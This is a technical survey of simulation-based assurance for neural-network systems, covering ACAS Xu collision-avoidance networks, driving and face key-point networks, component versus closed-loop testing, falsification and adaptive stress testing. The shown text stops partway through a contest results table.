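# Simulation-based assurance of neural-network systems and its relation to formal analysis

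## What is being assured, and with what evidence

Simulation-based assurance uses the results of simulated tests to judge whether a machine is safe enough to use. Engineers relied on it for aircraft and cars long before any of those machines used a neural network, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, to make decisions. The developer of a machine that uses a neural network can test the network alone, run the whole machine in a simulated world, compare the simulator with reality, prove theorems about a model of the machine, or record how the machine performs in operation.

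The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) divides validation methods into sampling-based failure analysis, which tries many cases and looks for failures, and formal methods. Formal analysis here means mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model of the system has a stated property for every case in a stated set. It does not include hazard analysis by checklist. Engineers often simulate instead because the systems are frequently too complex for formal verification and real-world testing during development can be too dangerous, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues).

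### Why nobody can read the rule off the weights

A neural network is a function made of layers of nodes, with many adjustable weights and biases. Each node multiplies the values in the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In the networks discussed below, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next hidden layer holds max(0, WV + B), where W is the table of weights and B is the list of biases.

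To train a network, a program starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a finite set of examples, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Developers expect the network to behave well on other inputs too, and it often does. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that networks can also react in wrong and unexpected ways to slight changes in an input.

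One can work out a tiny network's rule by hand. For example, a network that takes one input x, computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) in two hidden nodes, and adds the results outputs the absolute value of x. With 300 hidden nodes, this is impractical because each node either passes its sum on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own linear formula. Anyone can inspect the weights in the file, but no weight corresponds to a rule such as "turn right if the other aircraft is ahead".

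TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry today, has rules that a reviewer can read in its code. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the code extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line and considers an alert if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. A reviewer can check that rule against the written requirement and question the thresholds. However, the same review reports that even small changes to the TCAS rules can shift collision risk in ways that are difficult to predict, so each change needs extensive analysis. Readable code shows what the designers meant the component to do, but its effect on the aircraft has to be established separately, whether or not the component is a neural network.

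### The running example: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the generation after TCAS. Such systems are the last layer of protection, behind airspace design and air traffic control, and mostly act in the final minute before a potential collision. Engineers call the aircraft under control the ownship and the other one the intruder.

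The designers of ACAS X computed its avoidance rules instead of writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of available advisories, the probability of moving from each state to each other one, and penalties that are large for a collision and smaller for an alert or a change of direction. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method, then works backwards from the moment of collision to fill a table with an expected score for every pair of state and advisory. In flight, the software looks up the current state in this table and picks the advisory with the best score.

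The full table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Reducing it 180-fold still left 120 million states with five scores each, which needed over 2 GB, while older certified avionics could hold perhaps 120 MB. Julian et al. therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut storage to 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the reduced table's size. That single large network took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of values of two of the seven inputs, which eliminated the extra running time.

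| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
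| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

The last two inputs select one of the 45 networks (nine times five), and the other five are fed into it. The network produces five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no avoidance turn), weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees a second). Julian and colleagues describe six hidden layers of 45 nodes, but the networks that other researchers have since analysed have six layers of 50, hence the 300 nodes mentioned above.

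The ranges in the table come from the networks' training data, as reported in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). They are part of the system's operating conditions, meaning the speeds, weather, traffic and other circumstances in which someone claims the system is safe. A full statement of those conditions would also have to cover things that are not inputs, such as how large the sensor errors may be and whether the intruder may turn.

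Failure also has to be defined, usually as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten. The ACAS Xu networks receive no altitudes, only the time τ until vertical separation runs out, so Bak and Tran define failure as less than 500 ft of horizontal separation with no vertical separation left.

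These networks are a research prototype, whereas the operational ACAS Xu relies on certified lookup tables, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. In its March status report, the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), lists an ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, as published on 17 December 2020, and a Technical Standard Order for equipment makers, C211a, as signed in February 2026. A fault in the 45 networks is therefore no evidence of a fault in equipment built to DO-386. Researchers keep returning to the networks because they are small, publicly available and built for a real task.

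### One advisory, or a whole encounter

The 45 networks are one component of a system that includes everything else that determines whether two aircraft collide: the sensors, the software that turns their signals into a track of the intruder, the autopilot or pilot who carries out the turn, the ownship's flight dynamics, and the intruder. Component-level simulation tests a network alone on recorded or synthetic inputs, which its outputs do not affect. System-level simulation runs the network with simulated sensors, physics and other agents, so each output affects later inputs.

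That arrangement, in which a controller's actions change the state it then observes, is a closed loop. In Bak and Tran's model of ACAS Xu, the loop runs once a second. The software picks a network and evaluates it, the ownship begins to turn, and a second later the distance and angles have changed. The advisory also becomes the "previous advisory" and so determines which network runs next. Two aircraft approaching head-on at top speed close at 2,400 ft/s and cover the whole 60,760 ft in about 25 seconds. Whether they pass safely depends on about 25 successive advisories, each of which affects the state used to choose the next.

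An open-loop property is a condition on the outputs the network produces for given inputs in one execution. A standard example is that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. A closed-loop property is a condition on the whole system over time, such as "the two aircraft never collide". A network can satisfy many open-loop properties and still put an aircraft in danger, since the turn may come too late or the next advisory may undo it. Conversely, a bad advisory that lasts one second may do no harm if good ones follow.

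### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim to establish is that the network gives the right advisory for a given input. The natural evidence for it is component-level simulation, which runs the network and compares its output with the table. Julian and colleagues did this with their single large network at every state in their table and found a different advisory in 2.02% of them. This average is weak evidence about the states that matter most, because in a large part of the table the right advisory is to do nothing. Boniol and colleagues separated the two cases for five of the 45 small networks. These networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where its advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it called for a turn.

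The low figures may partly reflect a difference between tables. Boniol and colleagues' tables hold about 90 million states for each previous advisory, against 120 million in total in the 2018 paper, so the designers may have fitted these networks to a different table. Julian and colleagues reported 90% to 94% agreement on the turn advisories between their large network and their own table. Turns are still worth examining separately, whether or not the tables differ.

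Two difficulties remain even with perfect data. The first is that the designers' table may be the wrong standard for judging the network. Boniol and colleagues checked the table against ten properties that researchers had earlier proposed as sensible behaviour for the networks. Several failed for at least some previous advisories, so either the table or the properties must be wrong in those places. The second difficulty is that the network also accepts every value between the table's grid points. The table treats a state between grid points as the nearest grid point, so checking all 120 million entries establishes what the table will do for any state. Checking the network at the same points leaves out nearly all of its possible inputs. Showing that the network is right throughout a region requires a proof of an open-loop property.

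"The aircraft rarely collide" is a claim about a frequency, and it concerns the whole system. The evidence for it comes from simulating the system on encounters drawn at random from a statistical model of how aircraft fly. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million simulated encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter (about one in 6,900) with the final version of the small networks, and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks appear to have done about as well as the table, which is the goal of compressing it.

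The figure applies to real airspace only to the extent that the simulated encounters resemble real ones in their geometry, sensor errors and pilot responses. It is also an average, so a rate of one in 6,900 could mean either that failures are spread thinly over all encounters or that the system fails every time in one uncommon geometry. An operating record avoids the doubt about the simulator, but it accumulates slowly when accidents are rare. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions of jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours.

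The claim that the aircraft never collide, under stated assumptions, covers every starting position, speed and heading within the operating conditions, and there are infinitely many of those. One simulated collision is enough to refute it, provided that the run respects the assumptions. Such a run is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the claimed property fails. No number of clean runs can establish the claim, which requires a proof of a closed-loop property. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues judged an earlier test campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient to prove that faulty behaviour does not exist. Julian and colleagues, who designed the networks, also wrote that simulation can check millions of states but cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all of them.

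A proof holds only under its assumptions. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship also keeps its speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They concede that several of these assumptions are strong, but argue that a system should at least be safe under such favourable conditions. They found collisions in the prototype even under these conditions. They also checked the separation only once a second, a simplification they say could be removed. This matters because two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the whole 1,000 ft width of the danger zone between checks.

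The claims that a system "rarely" collides and that it "never" collides do not imply each other. A system that collides in a few encounter geometries fails the claim of "never" but may still prevent most of the collisions that would have happened without it. A system proved collision-free with perfect sensors could still do badly in real traffic, where sensors are noisy and intruders turn.

Developers bring such claims together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an unmanned aircraft with a neural network on board, they might cite a proof for encounters with an intruder flying straight, a simulated collision rate for all other encounters, and flight data showing that the real sensors are as accurate as the simulated ones. They also need evidence for the assumptions. For example, if the proof assumes that the aircraft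 starts its turn immediately, someone has to measure how long the real aircraft takes to start turning.

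## Testing the network alone, and whether the results predict system safety

A component-level test needs an input, the correct output for that input, and a limit on how far the network's output may differ from it. For the ACAS Xu networks, the input is five numbers and a table supplies the correct output. A network that steers a car by camera takes in an image of thousands of pixels, and no such table exists for images. Developers therefore have to decide where to get the images and who or what supplies the correct outputs.

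### Where the test inputs come from

The usual method is to hold back part of the recorded data, train the network on the rest, and measure its errors on the part it has not seen. A public dataset from Udacity, an online school that ran a self-driving competition in 2016, has 33,808 video frames for training and 5,614 frames from a separate video for testing. Each frame comes with the steering angle that the human driver chose. A standard score is the mean absolute error,

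MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the driver's angle, f(xᵢ) is the network's angle and n is the number of images. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, scored two networks from the competition, Autumn and Chauffeur, in this way. Their average errors were about 0.9 and 1.4 degrees.

Such a score depends heavily on which images are in the test set. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure probability as a sum over all the inputs it gets wrong, each weighted by how likely it is to occur in use. A held-out set gives a fair estimate of that sum only if it resembles the intended use. The Udacity test frames show only sunny weather, so the score does not indicate how well the network would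 drive in rain.

An average can also hide poor results on hard cases, as it did with ACAS Xu's turn advisories. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) scored three networks that use real dashboard video to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The weakest matched the driver in 78% of all frames but in only 32% of turns.

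Developers can also render the images. The rendering software has the exact position of everything in the scene, so nobody has to label the picture by hand, and a tester can change the light or the weather without changing anything else. But developers must check separately whether the network reacts to a rendered image as it would to a photograph.

Another method starts from an image with a known answer and alters it in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. The tool DeepTest, for example, rotates images and adds fog or rain. Other tools make changes too small for a person to notice, which tests security against an attacker more than performance in ordinary use. Altered images stay close to the originals, so this method cannot test the network on much beyond the data developers already have.

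Many of these tools aim to activate as many of the network's nodes as possible, by analogy with software tests that try to run every line of code. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this helps because, unlike a program variable, a node has no clear meaning of its own. A test suite may therefore activate every node and still have little to do with the property that matters.

### Searching for the worst images

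A tester can search for inputs on which the network performs badly, instead of sampling typical ones. The Luxembourg company IEE is developing a system that follows a driver's gaze and either warns an inattentive driver or takes control of the car. The system includes a network that takes a picture of a face and returns the positions of 27 key-points, such as points on the eyes and mouth. IEE trained the network on 18,120 rendered faces and tested it on 2,738 others. The average error was 1.8% of the size of the face, under the 5% that IEE regards as critical.

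In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) then searched for faces on which this network does badly. The search could tilt the head in three directions, by up to 30 degrees each way, and choose among ten face models. It starts with random settings, renders the faces, runs the network and measures the error at every key-point. It then mixes and randomly alters the most promising settings to produce new faces, and repeats this for two hours. Each of the 27 key-points is a separate target, because an average could hide a large error at one of them. The program stores the face with the largest error found so far for each key-point and concentrates on key-points whose error has not yet passed 5%.

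On average over 20 runs, the search found at least one face that pushed the error past the limit for more than 93% of the key-points (roughly 25 of the 27), compared with 41% (roughly 11) for random sampling. These are percentages of key-points, not of faces on which the network failed. Ul Haq and colleagues also warn that no network could avoid some of these errors, for instance where a shadow hides the key-point. The results therefore don't estimate how often the network fails in a car.

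Simulated tests are much more useful for finding out when the network fails. The researchers fitted simple decision rules to the search results, relating the error to the position of the head. For one mouth point on one face model, the average error was 4% while the head's pitch stayed below about 18 degrees, and 71% in a narrow range of more extreme positions. In one case with a large error, they moved the light source and confirmed that a shadow was the cause. They also found that one of the key-points with the largest errors appeared in only 79% of the training images, and IEE has since added more varied faces to its training data. The search also exposed a fault in the renderer, which had labelled some key-point positions incorrectly.

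These results don't show whether the gaze system would miss an inattentive driver. The system might ignore key-points in shadow and rely on the rest, in which case many of the errors would do no harm, or it might depend on the points that the network gets wrong. To find out, someone has to test the network together with the software that uses its output.

### How equal errors produce different drives

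Driving adds a complication because each error changes what the camera sees next. Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the network keeps the car's heading 0.5 degrees too far to the right. The car moves sideways at 20 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.17 m/s. If nothing corrects the error, the car is about 1.7 m off course after 10 seconds, enough to take it out of an ordinary lane.

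Now suppose the error alternates between 0.5 degrees to the right in one frame and 0.5 degrees to the left in the next. At 20 frames a second, the car moves less than a centimetre to one side and then back. Any score that averages the size of the errors, such as mean absolute error or mean squared error, is the same for both networks, although one of them leaves the road.

The condition "if nothing corrects the error" matters because a network in a closed loop can correct its own errors. When the car drifts off-centre, the camera images soon show it, and a good network steers back. This correction depends on how the network responds to off-centre images, which are rare in recordings of a careful driver. A network can therefore score well on the recordings but fail once its own small errors have moved the car off-centre.

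A large error can also be harmless. Suppose glare throws the heading off by 10 degrees for a single frame. The car moves about 17 cm sideways, and a network that recovers well corrects the offset over the next second or two. This network would fail a test that rejects any frame with an error above 2.5 degrees, even though its average error over the 10 seconds is only 0.05 degrees, a tenth of the average for the network that drifts off the road.

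### Comparing the two kinds of test on the same networks

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. They varied the amount and kind of training data, the number of layers and the training method, and tested each network at several points during training. The component-level score was the squared steering error on recordings of an automated expert driver. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather not used in training. Among the half of the networks with the lowest steering error, the correlation between the two scores had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other.

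Steering error can be a poor predictor of how well a network drives. Two of their networks had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers added noise to the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries from small mistakes. It rose to 0.77 when they added two side cameras, whose images resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way. This fits the idea that recordings of good driving leave out the situations in which the network most needs testing.

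There is less evidence for the drift explanation. Codevilla and colleagues made the same argument about steady and alternating errors, and devised a score that adds up the signed errors over several frames so that a steady bias stands out. To their surprise, it predicted driving no better than a plain average of the absolute errors. They also compared two networks with similar average errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The first usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Drift can therefore make a network's error score a poor guide to its driving, but a brief mistake at a critical moment can matter more.

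Ul Haq and colleagues (2019) examined whether component tests catch the failures that networks produce in a closed loop. They ran Autumn and Chauffeur through 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A network failed the component test if its average error over a scenario reached 2.5 degrees, and failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. The component test missed 22 of Autumn's 46 closed-loop failures and 17 of Chauffeur's 41. Whenever a network failed the component test in a scenario, it also failed the closed-loop test in that scenario.

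The same group repeated the comparison in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda. The component test missed 150 of 224 closed-loop failures. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The researchers then ran several hundred more scenarios to look for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the component test could replace the closed-loop test. Their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

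These figures depend on the choice of scenarios and limits. With the same limits, the component test missed 41% of Chauffeur's failures in the first study and 79% in the second. The 2.5-degree limit looks loose. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from the error that would carry a car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, and their figures match the heading calculation above. But a car with its front wheels turned follows a curve, and 2.5 degrees at the wheels would carry a car of ordinary length about 4 m sideways in that time. A stricter limit would catch more failures, although the researchers report that halving it does not change their conclusion. The networks drove safely in few scenarios (13 of 100 runs in the first study), so there were few cases in which the component test could raise a false alarm.

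### The replication that disagreed

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the 2019 study and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had two objections to the original design. First, the correct answers came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed its own path, so its images differed from the network's, especially once the network had begun to go off course. Second, averaging the error over a whole scenario can hide a few seconds of bad driving in a long stretch of normal driving.

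Stocco and colleagues trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car on a real 11-metre track and in a simulated copy of it. They provoked failures by corrupting the camera image with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. They scored only the 3 seconds before the car left the track. They took the correct steering angle for each frame to be the one a human driver had chosen in the most similar training image.

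| Study | Network | Closed-loop failures | Failures the component test missed | Safe runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ul Haq and colleagues, 50 scenarios | Autumn | 46 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| | Chauffeur | 41 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, 90 scenarios | Autumn | 76 | 40 | 14 | 1 |
| | Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 18 | 0 |
| | Komanda | 76 | 53 | 14 | 1 |
| Stocco and colleagues, simulated car | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
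| | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Stocco and colleagues, physical car | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 or 2 | 18 | 5 |

The last row gives two values for missed failures because the paper's table shows two missed failures, while its text reports none. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole run, as in the original study, the component test again missed many of the simulated car's failures, 11 of 18 for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. These counts come from their table, and the percentages in their text do not match them. The scoring method thus explains much of the difference between the studies.

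But a developer could not have used the improved score to predict the failures. The 3 seconds before a failure can be identified only after the car has driven off the track, and the images from those seconds exist only because the network was driving. Stocco and colleagues showed that the network's outputs contain large errors before most of these failures, which is useful for diagnosis. Their objection to the autopilot's images is fair if the aim is to explain a failure, but those images are a realistic choice for finding out what an ordinary component test would miss, because a test set normally comes from another driver.

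The failures may also have been unusually easy to detect. A heavily corrupted image tends to cause a large steering error immediately, whereas some of the failures that Ul Haq and colleagues describe grew out of small errors. The safe runs are less independent than they appear in the table, because all 18 for each network came from a single lap.

The false alarms on the physical car are examples of errors that cause no failure in a closed loop. In one of Autumn's false alarms, the network steered hard right through a bend where the human driver had steered moderately, and in another it began a left turn a few frames before the human did. The car stayed on the track both times. A component test with only one correct answer per image counts a different but safe driving style as an error.

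The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation between steering error and driving performance of 0.39 with ordinary recordings and 0.77 with better ones, although Stocco and colleagues cite them as having found none. All of these experiments show that component tests predict driving performance better when the test images include situations in which the car is going wrong. The dispute is over how much a developer can learn before a closed-loop run has supplied such images, and here the evidence favours Ul Haq and colleagues.

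All the networks in these closed-loop comparisons are old and only steer. For example, an automated expert set the speed in the CARLA experiments, and the radio-controlled car had a constant throttle. A modern network that also brakes and plans a path can recover, and fail, in ways that these networks could not. The correlations and miss rates are therefore no guide to current systems, but any closed loop has the feedback that causes the problem.

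In aviation, the ACAS Xu networks often disagreed with the lookup table where the table called for a turn, yet in simulated encounters their collision rate was about the same as the table's. The two results may come from different tables, but they suggest that many of the disagreements did little harm over a whole encounter.

### What component tests are good for

The most obvious advantage of testing the network alone is speed. Rendering a face for the IEE network took about 6 seconds, whereas a PreScan scenario could take 20 to 30 minutes. A developer can run thousands of component tests after every change to a network and reject bad versions before starting closed-loop runs. In the two PreScan studies, a large average error almost always meant that the car would leave its lane, so a failed component test was a good reason to skip the closed-loop runs. The 9 false alarms in 36 safe runs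 of the physical car suggest that this will not hold everywhere.

Component tests can also help choose between networks, provided that the score suits the purpose. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons, varying one feature of the training at a time. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only 6 of them, while the network whose error least often exceeded 10% of the correct steering angle was the best driver in 10.

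Testing the network alone can find a counterexample to an open-loop property, such as "the position error never exceeds 5% when the key-point is visible", without any closed-loop run. However, only a proof about the network could show that no counterexample exists.

Component tests can also supply the error patterns that a system-level simulation needs. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing both the component and the whole system, because studying a component alone may miss risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system. For the gaze system, a developer could use the decision rules from the search to simulate a driver whose head moves into the bad range, and check whether the warning still comes in time. An average error of 1.8% would be of little use for this, because the developer needs to know in which situations the errors occur, in which direction, and how long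 they last.

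## Whole-system simulation that searches for failures

Closed-loop runs are slow, and a well-developed system rarely fails in a randomly chosen one. Many developers therefore use a program to search for scenarios in which the system fails. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. A search can do the first two without producing a failure rate.

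### The parts of a closed-loop simulator

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues built a simulator to test prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system.

The scenario sets the starting conditions of a run. Lee and colleagues drew the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft from a statistical model of American radar records, and used starts likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. For a car, the scenario also includes the road and the weather. Together, the scenarios must cover the operating conditions.

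The sensor model turns the simulated world into the signals the system receives, and it should reproduce the errors of real sensors. The radar in this simulator had no noise, so the search could not find failures that noise causes. Even without noise, the signals were incomplete. For example, the software received the intruder's altitude but had to estimate its vertical speed.

The simulation should test the software that will go into the product, since a simplified copy may fail in different places. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and Lee and colleagues ran it without seeing its internal state.

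The physics model turns commands into motion and has to model delays and physical limits accurately. An aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute takes time to reach that rate, and the simulator has to include that delay.

The other agents are the people and machines the system has to deal with. The simulated pilots obeyed a first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. Until then they flew according to the statistical model, sometimes turning or diving towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues left out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots before any advisory, and concluded that such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model.

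The pass or fail rule decides which runs count as failures, so a mistake in it can distort a whole study. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same random tests of a driving network under two rules. One rule counted a collision only if the computed distance between two objects fell to zero. The other also used the simulator's collision sensor, which often registered a crash while the computed distance was still slightly above zero. On a straight road, random testing averaged 1.7 violations per four-hour session under the distance rule and 6.2 with the sensor added.

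### Falsification

Falsification means searching simulated runs for a counterexample. It starts by turning the safety requirement into a number, often called the robustness, that is positive when a run is safe and negative when it is not. For the requirement that two aircraft stay at least 500 ft apart, the number is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 500)

where d(t) is the distance between them in feet at time t. An optimiser then changes the scenario, runs the simulator again, and keeps the changes that lower ρ. It stops when ρ falls below zero or the budget runs out.

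For example, suppose two aircraft fly towards each other on parallel tracks 2,000 ft apart and will pass in 30 seconds, closing at 1,000 ft/s. At some point the intruder starts to drift sideways towards the ownship. When the sideways gap has shrunk to 1,500 ft, the avoidance system tells the ownship to move away. The pilot reacts five seconds later, and the ownship then moves away at 100 ft/s. If the intruder drifts at v ft/s for the last D seconds before they pass, the gap at that moment is

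2,000 − vD + 100 × max(0, D − 500/v − 5)

The aircraft close so quickly that this is almost exactly their smallest distance. The optimiser can change v and D.

| Run | Drift speed v (ft/s) | Drift time D (s) | Smallest distance (ft) | ρ (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 1,200 | 700 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 883 | 383 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 | 783 | 283 |
| 4 | 150 | 15 | 417 | −83 |

The fourth run is a counterexample. A pass or fail result would have been "pass" for each of the first three runs, leaving the optimiser no way to tell which was closest to failure. In contrast, ρ shows that a faster and longer drift brings the aircraft closer to failure.

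The result depends on the range of scenarios the engineer allows. If the drift speed cannot exceed 100 ft/s, no search will find a failure. The gap shrinks by at most another 500 ft during the pilot's delay. After that, the ownship moves away at least as fast as the intruder approaches, so the aircraft never come within 1,000 ft of each other. This argument is a proof for the toy system, but nobody starts with such a proof for a real system, and a search that finds no failure does not provide one.

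The choice of measure also affects the search. A near mid-air collision has a horizontal limit of 500 ft and a vertical limit of 100 ft, so a natural measure at each moment is the larger of (horizontal separation − 500) and (vertical separation − 100). If the aircraft are 3,000 ft apart horizontally and 200 ft apart vertically, these are 2,500 and 100. The measure is then 2,500, and a small change in altitude does not affect it, so the optimiser gets no guidance on altitude until the aircraft are close horizontally.

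### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure tends to find absurd ones. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving system can prevent the resulting crash. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. It needs a probability model of the disturbances, meaning everything in the simulated world that varies by chance, such as gusts of wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the task is to

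maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the run ends in failure.

In the example above, a drift of 120 ft/s for the full 30 seconds also breaks the requirement, by about 17 ft. The probability model has to describe how pilots fly, because that determines whether this failure is more likely than a drift of 150 ft/s for 15 seconds.

Lee and colleagues solve this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest total reward. Here the program chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances, and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then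 searches for more likely ones.

The ACAS X program's internal state was hidden, so the search could not set the disturbances directly and instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. Monte Carlo tree search tried many sequences and devoted more of its runs to those whose opening steps had received high rewards.

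Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit applies only to individual paths, and a million unlikely paths can add up to a considerable risk. The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues concede that the search can get stuck on a local one. They add that the method needs accurate models of all the actors in the scenario.

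### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS on large aircraft. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend. They did not test the 45 ACAS Xu neural networks, which advise left and right turns, so their results are not evidence about those networks. The method would work on them too, since it needs only a simulator that can run the system.

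| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | in 18 of the 100 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | in 25 of the 100 |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 starting situations |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 starting situations |

The 18% in the first row is not a failure rate, because the aircraft started in situations likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and for each start the search tried 2,000 ways for the pilots to fly and returned the one with the highest reward. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time, it found no near mid-air collisions.

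In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so an advisory to climb that was right when the system issued it sent the now lower aircraft up towards the other one. Many of the other failures required pilots to fly in ways that Lee and colleagues consider very rare, such as first manoeuvring against the advisory. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then raise more unnecessary alerts.

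The three-aircraft search exposed a fault in the logic itself. ACAS X systems on different aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then get the same instruction and hold the same vertical rate until they meet. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

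To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other did not. The difference between 10 and 22 starting situations is better evidence than the difference between 28 and 39 paths, because the search kept up to ten paths from each start and these may be variants of one failure. The difference in starting situations favours ACAS X, as did ordinary random simulations. The search also found a weakness specific to ACAS X, which alerts later than TCAS. This avoids needless alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

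### Random, optimised and learned search

The yearly ARCH-COMP contest, in which research teams run their tools on the same simulated systems, is the best recent comparison of search methods. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Excluding a set of artificial models, the part of the contest with a fixed input format had 24 requirements on six systems, including a gearbox, a pacemaker and two neural-network controllers.

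Uniform random search, the baseline, found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the 24 requirements and found none in any attempt for five. The table compares it with ForeSee, which combines numerical optimisation with a tree search over the parts of the requirement, and CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
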